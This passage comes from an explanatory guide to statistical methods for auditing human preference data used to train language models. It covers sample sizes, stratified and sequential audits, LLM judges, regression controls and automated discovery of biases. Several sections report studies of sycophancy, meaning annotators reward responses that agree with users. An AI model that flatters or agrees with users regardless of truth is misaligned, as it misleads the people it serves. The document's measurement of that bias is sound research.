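for a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power. For a rate of 52%, this gives about 4,900 pairs, more than five times the 865 checks for an error rate, even though both calculations concern a difference of 2 points. Choices near 50% vary more than errors near 10%, which multiplies the requirement by 2.8. The demand for 80% power roughly doubles it again, because an interval with a margin of exactly 2 points would miss a true 2-point lean about half the time.

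An audit needs relatively few labels to detect a large bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculated that 114 observations would distinguish a 65% win rate from 50% with 90% power. But Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that most comparisons between models in large preference datasets had such small margins that detecting them would take far more judgements than people usually collect.

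The work needed to find discordant pairs depends on the feature. A program can measure length across an entire dataset in seconds, but somebody has to read the responses to detect flattery. If only one comparison in four is discordant, finding 4,900 discordant pairs means reading 19,600 comparisons.

These numbers also assume that every label is independent, but labels from the same annotator usually resemble one another. Some people consistently like long answers and others don't. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between annotators. If each annotator supplies m labels, the variance of the estimate grows by the design effect

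1 + (m − 1)ρ

Standard errors and interval widths grow by the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With 50 labels per annotator and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, which raises the required number of discordant pairs from 4,900 to about 16,900.

| Rate at which annotators choose the response with the feature | Discordant pairs if labels are independent | Discordant pairs with 50 per annotator and ρ = 0.05 |
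|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 290 |
| 60% | 194 | 670 |
| 55% | 783 | 2,700 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 16,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 67,700 |

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, nobody has directly measured this correlation among the annotators of feedback data. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on it. At ρ = 0.01, the test for a 52% lean needs about 7,300 pairs. Correlations can also be much higher in related data. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts when it collected 20 language-model responses to each of 120 prompts, so its 2,400 responses were worth only about 407 independent ones.

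Recruiting more annotators helps more than collecting more labels from the same ones. One person's labels, however many there are, are worth at most 1/ρ independent labels, or 20 if ρ is 0.05. The 16,900 pairs in the example require 338 annotators. If each annotator judged only ten pairs, about 7,100 pairs would be enough, but they would require about 710 annotators. About 20 workers supplied most of HH-RLHF. At ρ = 0.05, their labels would be worth at most 400 independent ones as evidence of how workers of this kind choose, which is enough to detect a lean of about 57% but not one of 52%.

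The design effect applies when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about annotators beyond those in the dataset. If the auditor only wants to know how many labels in this dataset are wrong, a simple random sample of its records gives a valid estimate without any correction, even if one person made all the errors.

### Putting the checks where they count

A simple random sample spends most of its checks on whatever is most common. If an auditor knows that errors concentrate in one part of the data, it is more efficient to divide the records into strata and sample each one separately. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division in 1934. The number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to

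N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of records in the stratum and p its error rate. Large strata deserve more checks, and so do strata with error rates closer to 50%, where the outcome of each check is harder to predict.

Suppose 9,000 records have an error rate of 2% and another 1,000 have a rate of 30%. The formula gives 9,000 × 0.14 = 1,260 for the large stratum and 1,000 × 0.458 = 458 for the small one. The small stratum should get 458/1,718, or about 27%, of the checks, although it holds only 10% of the records. Estimating the overall error rate to within 1 percentage point would take about 1,760 checks with a simple random sample, 1,480 with checks divided in proportion to stratum size, and 1,130 with Neyman's allocation (ignoring the reduction for small datasets).

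The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling. With 1,000 checks, the auditor might find 15 errors among 730 records from the large stratum and 81 among 270 from the small one. Pooling these errors gives a rate of 9.6%, twice the true rate of 4.8%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each checked record by one divided by its probability of selection. A record in the large stratum had a probability of 730/9,000, so it stands for 12.3 records, while one in the small stratum had a probability of 270/1,000 and stands for 3.7. The weighted errors add up to 485 in 10,000, or 4.85%. Reweighting annotators to match a population works the same way, except that here the auditor set the selection probabilities and knows them exactly.

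Neyman's formula requires the error rates that the audit is meant to estimate. Choi and colleagues therefore run a pilot of ten checks per stratum and use it to estimate how to divide the remaining checks. Because the pilot results affect how many more checks each stratum gets, simply averaging all the checks could bias the estimate. They instead count the errors found in the pilot, use only the second round to estimate the number of errors in the records outside the pilot, and add the two numbers.

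In practice, Neyman's allocation may be only slightly better than proportional allocation. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of the language model GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and divided its answers into strata by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points when checks were allocated in proportion to stratum size and 2.41 points with the ideal Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Giving every stratum the same number of checks raised the error to 4.56 points, because it put too many checks in tiny strata.

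The model's stated confidence was often badly wrong, but that didn't invalidate the estimates. A stratification variable only has to separate records with different error rates. For feedback data, an auditor could try stratifying by vendor, topic, recorded strength of preference or the gap between a reward model's two scores. Automatic error detectors can also define strata, as long as the auditor still samples the records they don't flag.

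Perhaps none of these variables separates the comparisons well. Lee shows that no allocation does much better than a proportional one when all types of prompt are about equally informative about a preference, as they were in most of the comparisons Lee examined.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An auditor who plans 865 checks may feel sure of the answer after 400. The ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for stopping then, because its guarantee assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor recalculates it after every check and stops when the result looks convenient, a chance run of results is more likely to mislead. A confidence sequence does allow early stopping. It is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability, however often the auditor looks and whenever the audit stops.

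In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) present ATLAS, a method that combines confidence sequences with uneven sampling. They developed it for programmes that pay landowners for the wildlife on their land, where cameras produce many more species records than experts can check. The auditor estimates an error rate as follows.

1. Divide the records into strata, for example by the species on the submitted label, and predict the error rate in each. The predictions start at 50%, and every check updates them.
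2. Estimate the overall error rate by adding the errors found so far to those predicted among the unchecked records.
3. Pick a stratum at random. In the error-rate experiments, 30% of the selection probability followed the number of unchecked records, which kept every stratum in play, and 70% followed Neyman's rule with the predicted error rates.
4. Have an expert check one random record from that stratum, and use the result to correct the estimate.
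5. Rule out every overall error rate that the corrected estimates have made implausible. Stop when the remaining range is narrow enough, and otherwise return to the first step with updated predictions.

The correction in the fourth step is a form of inverse-probability weighting:

Z = estimate + M/(N × π) × (result − predicted error rate)

Here M is the number of unchecked records in the stratum, N the size of the dataset and π the probability of picking the stratum. The result is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one.

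In the earlier example, the small stratum held 1,000 of the 10,000 records. With a predicted error rate of 30% and a selection probability of 27%, a wrong label raises the estimate by 0.26 and a correct one lowers it by 0.11. If the prediction is accurate, these corrections cancel out on average. If the true rate is 40%, they average +0.037 per check in this stratum, or +0.01 across all checks. This offsets the error in the prediction, which was 10 points too low for a tenth of the records and so made the estimate 0.01 too low. Bad predictions therefore make the Z values vary more but don't bias them.

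The stopping rule works like two gamblers betting on each candidate error rate m, each starting with one unit of money. One bets that the next Z will be above m, and the other that it will be below. After each check, the first gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − m) and the second's by 1 − λ(Z − m), where λ is the stake, which each gambler chooses before seeing the result. The auditor rules out m when either gambler reaches 2/α, which is about 44 at the 95.5% confidence level that Lin and colleagues use (α = 0.045). If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever reaching that threshold. With two gamblers, the probability of ever ruling out the true rate is therefore at most 4.5%.

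Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya for which experts had already supplied corrections. Estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points took a median of 603 checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also permits stopping at any time. The way ATLAS selects records explains only a small part of the difference, because it needed just 814 checks when it picked them uniformly at random. It needed about 2,450 when the researchers fixed all the predictions at 50%. Most of the benefit evidently came from learning that some submitted labels are wrong much more often than others.

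An audit that can stop at any time can require more checks than a fixed-size one when such differences are small or hard to learn. On a set of corrected ImageNet photo labels spread over 964 categories, ATLAS needed 1,394 checks, while a conventional fixed-size sample would have needed about 750. Poor predictions can also eliminate the reduction in checks. On the Kenyan data, very overconfident predictions made ATLAS 43% slower than random selection with the same predictions. Reversing the ranking of uncertain and certain strata for only the first 25 checks also eliminated the reduction.

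ATLAS can also focus on the errors that matter most for a particular purpose. The Kenyan landowners' payments depend partly on a diversity score, which fell from 8.16 with the submitted labels to 4.94 after the experts' corrections. Mistaking cattle for a lion inflates the score by adding a rare species, but confusing two common, related species hardly changes it. Similarly, an auditor checking for length bias can skip comparisons between equally long responses, because correcting those labels can't change the estimated bias.

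One difficulty in applying ATLAS to preferences is that a preference label, unlike a species label, gives little indication of how likely it is to be wrong, because it records only whether the annotator picked the first or the second response. Auditors would have to define the strata using other information, and if error rates hardly differ between those strata, ATLAS will only modestly reduce the number of labels they must check.

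The second and more serious difficulty is that the expert's judgement may not be a reliable standard. Lin and colleagues treat experts' corrections as true, which is reasonable for most images labelled "zebra", though they acknowledge that experts can err. With preferences, there may be no correct answer. Even where a written guideline settles the answer, reviewers will sometimes misapply it. If 5% of labels are wrong and reviewers misjudge 10% of both correct and incorrect labels, they will reject 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of the labels. A larger audit would only estimate the 14% more precisely. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this when the reviewers' error rates are known, but an auditor cannot estimate those rates from one judgement per record and needs repeated reviews or a panel that resolves disagreements.

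### Letting a language model check most of the records

A language model used as a judge can check a whole dataset for a fraction of what people would cost, but its mistakes distort the estimated error rate. Suppose that 90% of the labels are correct and that the judge is right 90% of the time about both correct and wrong labels. It accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the labels, which suggests an error rate of 18% when the true rate is 10%.

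If people check enough records to estimate the judge's own error rates, the auditor can work backwards to the true share of correct labels:

share correct = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of correct labels that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong labels that it accepts. In the example, the formula gives (0.82 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9, which is the true share of correct labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses similar estimates in a test with a controlled rate of false alarms, which is useful for deciding whether to accept or reject a batch.

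However, this correction can require more human work than an audit without a judge, because dividing by s − f magnifies the uncertainty in s and f. With the judge in the example, reaching a margin of 2 points takes about 1,350 human checks, while checking a random sample directly takes 865. If half the labels were wrong, using the judge would still take about 1,350 human checks, but direct checking would take 2,401. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage when the share being estimated is close to one half. A judge is therefore more promising for estimating how often responses have a common feature than for estimating a low error rate.

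To test how often judges save human labels, Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge one another's answers to the MMLU-Pro questions, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Even with unlimited free judgements, only six pairs would have needed fewer human labels than direct checking. On MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker Llama model, would have saved about 31% of the human labels. With the price of running the judges included, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55 across the pairs.

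These results concern one way of using a judge. It uses the human checks only to learn about the judge, and ignores what they reveal directly about the labels. Prediction-powered inference uses both. People check a random sample, and the auditor adjusts their result by how much the judge's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on the whole dataset:

share correct = human result on the sample + w × (judge's result on all records − judge's result on the sample)

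The weight w determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. In the example with 90% correct labels, the best weight is about 0.5, which reduces the number of human checks from 865 to about 530. With w = 1, the number would rise to about 900. The weight has to be estimated from the data, and Choi and colleagues point to research showing that doing this with few labels can add substantial uncertainty. Estimating the weight still seems the better approach for an ordinary audit, because an uninformative judge can get a weight near zero.

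Asking the same judge the same question repeatedly adds little, because its answers tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to such votes. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 votes are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Errors also accumulate when a model performs several steps. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) used a model to classify research papers in five stages, and a person who could not see its answers reviewed a sample of 1,000 records. The model's labels were right 76% to 94% of the time at each stage, but multiplying the five rates gave 41.5%. Correcting for this reduced the main count from 2,329 to about 967, and could not recover anything the model had missed. A judge can accumulate errors in the same way if it first decides whether one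 response is flattering, then whether the other is, and finally whether the annotator chose correctly.

The greatest risk in a bias audit is that the judge shares the bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that estimates can become biased when a judge's performance is uneven across the data. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones overall, but 50% of those that wrongly favour the longer response, because it is also biased towards length. If 15% of the labels favouring the longer response are wrong, and the judge still accepts 90% of the correct ones, it accepts 84% of this group in total. A correction based on its overall error rates would then estimate that 7.5% are wrong, half the true figure. To avoid this, the auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for labels favouring the longer and the shorter response,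 which takes more human checks. The people who make those checks must not share the preference for length either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treated the human votes on Chatbot Arena as correct when estimating its judges' accuracy, which an auditor of those votes cannot do.

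## How can a suspected bias be tested?

An auditor often starts by suspecting a particular bias, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with the user. To test for it, the auditor compares how often annotators chose the response with that feature to how often they would have chosen it if the feature had made no difference. The second number is usually hard to know, because longer answers, for example, may also be better. It is easiest to know when the feature is the order in which responses appear on the screen, since that has nothing to do with the responses themselves.

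### Position

An auditor can test for position bias without knowing which responses are better, by having a program randomize the order of each pair. The second response is then on average as good as the first, so annotators who ignore the order will choose it about half the time. If the share differs from 50% by more than chance would explain, the annotators have a position bias.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In the other 22%, their pooled preference was zero. A test for order bias uses only the 7,118 decided comparisons, of which the second response won about 3,791, or 53.3%. If order made no difference, the expected number would be 3,559, with a standard deviation of √7,118 / 2 ≈ 42. The observed number is 5.5 standard deviations higher, a gap that chance alone would produce in about one in 26 million datasets.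 The 95% confidence interval for the second response's share is 52.1% to 54.4%.

This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although each annotator judged many of them. The lean would still be significant at the 5% level unless the design effect exceeded 7.9, which would require an intraclass correlation of 0.14 with 50 labels per annotator.

The lean towards the second response is therefore probably real, but it may not be a position bias. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have been more impressed by whatever they read last. Randomising the order would have ruled out the first explanation, so the researchers evidently could not assume the order was random. The annotators' helpfulness ratings lean the same way, with the second response rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. These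 ratings don't settle whether the lean is a position bias, because annotators could see both responses when they gave them.

The second response won 55.6% of the time when annotators preferred one response only slightly, and 51.6% when they preferred one more strongly. This is weak evidence of a position bias, because order should matter most when two responses are close. But the same pattern could appear if the second response more often came from a slightly stronger model, which would also tend to win by small margins.

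The researchers considered the difference of 5.1 points too small to matter much and kept the data. For the models that read both responses at once, they added a copy of each comparison with the order reversed and the label changed to match. This stops a model from learning to prefer the second position, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If the order misled an annotator, both copies label the worse response as better. Bradley–Terry reward models score each response separately and never receive the order, so reversing it makes no difference to them. If the order was random, a position bias only moves the win rates in their training data closer to 50%. If stronger models wrote more of the second responses, a bias towards the second position exaggerates those models' lead.

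An auditor can separate the effect of position from the effect of the responses themselves by showing a sample of comparisons to new annotators in both orders. Suppose one model's responses win 58% of the time when they come second and 52% when they come first. The average of 55% reflects the responses themselves, and the 3-point difference from that average in each order reflects their position.

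### Counting discordant pairs

For a feature of the responses, the simplest test uses the same arithmetic on discordant pairs.

1. Define the feature and mark which responses have it, without looking at the labels. For a feature that comes in degrees, such as length, mark which response has more of it.
2. Among the n discordant pairs, count the number k in which annotators chose the response with the feature, and calculate z = (2k − n)/√n. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.
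3. Report the win rate k/n with its confidence interval, and the share of all comparisons that were discordant.

Statisticians call this a sign test. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports counts on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that can be tested this way. The researchers, most of them at Meta, took comparisons in which the user had made a claim and had a language model place each response on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The team also checked the model's judgements of whether a response agreed inappropriately, and these matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

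| Dataset | Comparisons | Discordant pairs | More agreeable response chosen | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 10,900 (60%) | 58.8% | 18.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 6,150 (48%) | 58.9% | 14.0 |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 9,900 (30%) | 52.5% | 5.0 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a different measure, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. This gap is 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena. In discordant pairs, where one response is more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable one is chosen at almost the same rate in both datasets. HH-RLHF looks more sycophantic on this measure because a larger share of its pairs are discordant.

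The z of 5.0 for Community Alignment is too high. Its annotators chose among four responses, and the researchers turned each choice into three comparisons that share the chosen response. If those three comparisons were completely redundant, z would fall to 2.9. Correlations between one annotator's choices would also lower all three z values.

### Confounding

A sign test can show that annotators chose agreeable responses more often than others, but not that they chose them for being agreeable. When the user is right, a good answer also agrees with the user, so annotators may have chosen it for its quality.

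A raw win rate can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose one response is clearly longer in each of 1,000 comparisons, and annotators chose the longer one in 606. The sign test gives z = 6.7, which appears to show a strong length bias. The auditor then asks experts which responses were correct.

| Correctness | Comparisons | Longer response chosen | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer response is correct | 400 | 324 | 81% |
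| Only the shorter response is correct | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| Both correct or both wrong | 500 | 260 | 52% |
| Total | 1,000 | 606 | 60.6% |

When only one response is correct, it wins about four times in five, whether it is long or short. Longer responses win overall mainly because they are more often the correct ones. Correctness is a confounder because it influences the choice and is correlated with length. When the two responses are equally correct, the longer one wins 52% of the time, and 500 comparisons are too few to distinguish that from 50%.

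Confounding can also hide a bias. If shorter responses were more often correct, annotators who strongly prefer longer responses might still choose the longer one only half the time.

Separating the comparisons this way works only as well as the auditor can measure the confounder. Suppose the experts misclassify half of the comparisons in which only one response is correct as "both correct or both wrong". That row would then hold 750 comparisons, and the longer response would win 433 of them, or 57.7%. Most of this apparent preference for length would come from differences in correctness that the auditor believed had been removed.

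Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided their comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid and what it was about. On valid factual claims, where annotators may well have been right to choose agreement, the gap in favour of agreeable responses was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena.

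The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That conclusion fits Community Alignment and, on these figures, HH-RLHF better than it fits Chatbot Arena, where the 23.4-point gap is the largest among the eight groups they highlight. They required only that a group contain more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the gaps of 3.4 and −2.3 could be noise if their groups were small. Smitha Milli, who worked on the study, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the most favorable results.

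### Regression with controls

Dividing the data by one confounder is easy, but dividing it by ten at once leaves hardly any comparisons in each group. Logistic regression handles many features together by assuming that their effects add up:

P(first response chosen) = σ(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference between the two responses on one feature, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient b₁ measures how much the first feature matters when the differences on all the others stay the same. The constant b₀ measures any preference for the response in the first position.

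Coefficients are easier to compare if the auditor first divides each difference by its standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.3 then means that a lead of one standard deviation raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to σ(0.3), or about 57%. For small coefficients, dividing by four approximates this increase, here 7.5 percentage points. The effect is smaller when other features already make a response likely to win. The same coefficient raises a 90% chance only to 92.4%.

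For the invented table, a regression on length alone gives the longer response a coefficient of 0.43, which corresponds to its win rate of 60.6%. Adding correctness to the regression reduces the length coefficient to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.075, and the coefficient for correctness is 1.36. Ordinary standard errors assume independent labels, so with real data an auditor should instead estimate the standard errors by repeatedly resampling annotators, each with all their labels.

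Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did the best-known analysis of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, writing quality and empathy. They coded each feature as +1, 0 or −1 in the regression. They also used a prior, a starting assumption that every effect was close to zero.

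The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. A single feature changed a response's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the features that raised this chance most, but truthfulness also raised it.

Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with what the user stated and with what the user implied as separate features. The two overlapped so much that the regression could not reliably estimate their separate effects, a problem called collinearity, so they reported the combined effect. This probably moves agreement up the ranking, since the other features have only one coefficient each.

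They also repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data, and again with individual features left out to simulate an unmeasured confounder. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors of choices, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted them better. Leaving out known features is reassuring only if the unmeasured ones resemble them. Length, for example, was not one of the measured features, although GPT-4's judgements of which response was more concise or more thorough probably captured part of it.

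### Style control

Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression to rank language models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that then ran the site added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

σ(strength of A − strength of B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

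where each z is a difference in style and each g its coefficient. People who want a ranking look at the strengths, while an auditor of the votes is more interested in the style coefficients. Including the strengths means that a model which writes both long and good answers doesn't by itself make length look valuable.

LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before standardising it. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is a third of the sum, than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it is about 2%.

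| Style feature | Coefficient with layout only | Coefficient with length and layout |
|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 |

Lists appear to have fairly little effect once the regression includes length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The length coefficient of 0.249 raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini dropped from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

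LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone in 2025, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length was 0.238, while none of the coefficients for emojis or tone exceeded 0.043 in either direction. Tone appears to matter more in the raw win rates. According to LMArena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this comparison doesn't control for length or for which model wrote the answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them, which makes the request a confounder.

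Arena still maintained a style-controlled table for text in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that the table lacked a recent model, and a maintainer updated it by hand. The ranking code and a fraction of the votes are public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, so outsiders can estimate the style coefficients. Scale AI's competing ranking also controls for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. Voters may prefer whichever answer appears first, and an auditor can't check for this if the dataset doesn't record how long each answer took.

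LMSYS acknowledges that style control doesn't prove that length caused people to vote as they did. When a model writes out its reasoning, for example, its answer becomes longer and may also become more accurate. The strength scores measure each model's average quality, so they don't account for a model's longer answers being better than its shorter ones. The regression will then count some of accuracy's effect on votes as an effect of length. LMSYS planned randomised trials for this reason. An auditor can also rewrite responses so that only one feature changes, which is how some adversarial test sets work.

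### Controlling for too much

Adding controls doesn't always improve a test. Suppose an auditor suspects that annotators favour flattery and controls for how friendly each response sounds. If annotators prefer flattering responses because they sound friendly, the control removes the effect the auditor is looking for. The coefficient for flattery may fall to zero even though annotators choose flattering responses far more often than equally good responses without flattery.

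This objection applies to the regression by Sharma and colleagues. Their coefficient for agreement estimates its effect among responses that are equally empathetic, friendly, engaging and persuasive. If agreeing with users makes a response seem more empathetic, the empathy coefficient includes part of the effect of agreement, and the total effect could be larger than the agreement coefficient suggests.

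Style control has a related problem. If one recipe is longer because it includes the oven temperature, the extra length is part of what makes it useful. Attributing all the votes that correlate with length to style would take credit away from the model that gave the complete recipe. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) likewise accept in *A Long Way to Go*, their study of length in feedback data, that it may be legitimate to reward length because longer answers can be more informative.

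The reference judgement determines which controls belong in the regression. If the guidelines exclude layout, for example, the auditor should control for content, including correctness and completeness, but not for how clear or professional the response looks, since layout may affect ratings through those impressions. Where the standard leaves a control open to dispute, it helps to report the result with and without that control to show how much the result depends on the choice.

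### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test measures how well a group of features together predicts the label. The auditor trains a classifier on only part of each record, such as the length and layout of the two responses, and checks how often it predicts the label correctly on comparisons it hasn't seen. As in a two-sample classifier test, all of an annotator's comparisons should go into the same half of the data, and so should all comparisons that share a prompt. The auditor can also give the classifier the full text of the responses without the prompt. If it still predicts the labels well, annotators' choices may have had little to do with how well the response answered the question.

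Researchers used such tests earlier on datasets for deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Classifiers given only the second sentence often predicted the right label, because the people who wrote those sentences tended to use different words for different labels.

Singhal and colleagues ran what is in effect the simplest such test on preference data, using a rule that always picks the longer response. Of their three datasets, only WebGPT has labels from annotators, who compared answers to general questions. The preferences in Stack come from upvotes on technical answers. Those in RLCD come from the prompts used to generate the responses, which asked a model for either good or bad answers.

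| Dataset | Always picking the longer response | Reward model | Reward model after balancing length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% |

In all three datasets, the length rule achieves roughly half of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Reward models don't necessarily get half their accuracy from length, because other features may lead to the same choices. To see how much the models could learn without a length imbalance, the researchers grouped comparisons by length difference, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded some until the longer response won as often as the shorter one in each group. On Stack, the reward model still reached 61.9%, so the upvotes contained plenty of information besides length. On WebGPT, it did little better than guessing, although part of the loss may come from having fewer comparisons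 to learn from.

The researchers also trained a language model on WebGPT's questions, rewarding it only for reaching a target length. Its answers beat the untrained version's in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained with the usual reward model. The language models that judged these comparisons may also have been biased towards longer answers.

A high score on a partial-input test is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove bias. In the invented table, always picking the longer response would predict 60.6% of the choices, even though length hardly influenced them. The result also depends on which features count as superficial. Sharma and colleagues reached 71.3% with 23 features, but these included truthfulness and relevance, so the score is not evidence that annotators chose superficially.

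A score near 50% doesn't rule out a bias either, because annotators' opposite leanings can cancel out in the pooled data. A classifier that was also given the identity of each comparison's annotator could detect those leanings.

### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 40 features at the 5% level will get two false alarms on average if none of the features matters. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

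Ignoring the correlation between one annotator's labels makes this much worse. With a design effect of 3.45, as in the earlier example with 50 labels per annotator, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of about 29%. The auditor would then get about 12 false alarms among the 40 features.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 40 features then needs a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. This stricter threshold raises the sample needed to detect a 52% lean with 80% power from about 4,900 independent discordant pairs to about 10,300.

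The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags, which is often what an auditor with a long list of suspects wants. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with twice that, and so on. The auditor then flags the feature with the largest p-value within its limit and every feature with a smaller one. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0030, 0.0046 and 0.021, and all the later ones exceed their limits. The procedure flags the first four features, while Bonferroni would flag only two. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, which may not be true of overlapping features.

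Both methods require the auditor to count every test. An auditor who measures length in words, characters and tokens, tries each with and without controls, and reports the most striking result has run six tests. Dividing the data by topic, country or the validity of the user's claim adds more. The simplest protection is to explore one half of the data freely, write down the few features and controls that look important, and test only those on the other half. This matters even more when software proposes the features, since it may try hundreds of them.

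## How can biases be found that nobody thought to look for?

A sign test or a regression can only examine a feature that somebody has named. Researchers suspected length and flattery because they had read many chatbot answers, but few people would have thought to count the answers in Community Alignment that mention eco-friendly web hosting. Two methods let software propose the features. Inverse Constitutional AI asks a language model why annotators might have chosen as they did. What's In My Human Feedback? (WIMHF) first identifies how the paired responses differ and only then uses the labels.

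### Principles that reproduce the labels

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts from the preference labels and searches for a list of at most n principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those labels as possible. The procedure has five steps.

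1. Show a language model one comparison with its label and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Do this for many comparisons.
2. Group similar principles by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. Keep one random principle from each group.
4. Have the model apply each remaining principle to each comparison. It answers that the principle favours the first response, favours the second, or isn't relevant.
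5. Discard principles that don't help, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. Rank the others by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keep the top n.

The fourth step matters most, because a language model can invent a plausible reason for any single choice. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, the constitutions did no better than chance on data with reversed labels.

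The hardest test used reversed labels from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with four annotators each, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Without principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles derived from 65 comparisons, it matched 66% of the labels on 65 others. The principles must have carried information from the labels, since GPT-4o usually chose the other response without them. On the original labels, the principles brought no improvement because GPT-4o already agreed with most annotators. Real feedback usually resembles the original labels more than the reversed ones, so high agreement on real feedback is only weak evidence that the principles are the right ones.

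To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 comparisons. A principle's relevance is the share of comparisons to which it applies, as classified by the model, and its accuracy is the share of those in which it matches the label.

| Choose the response that… | Chatbot Arena: accuracy (relevance) | PRISM: accuracy (relevance) |
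|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
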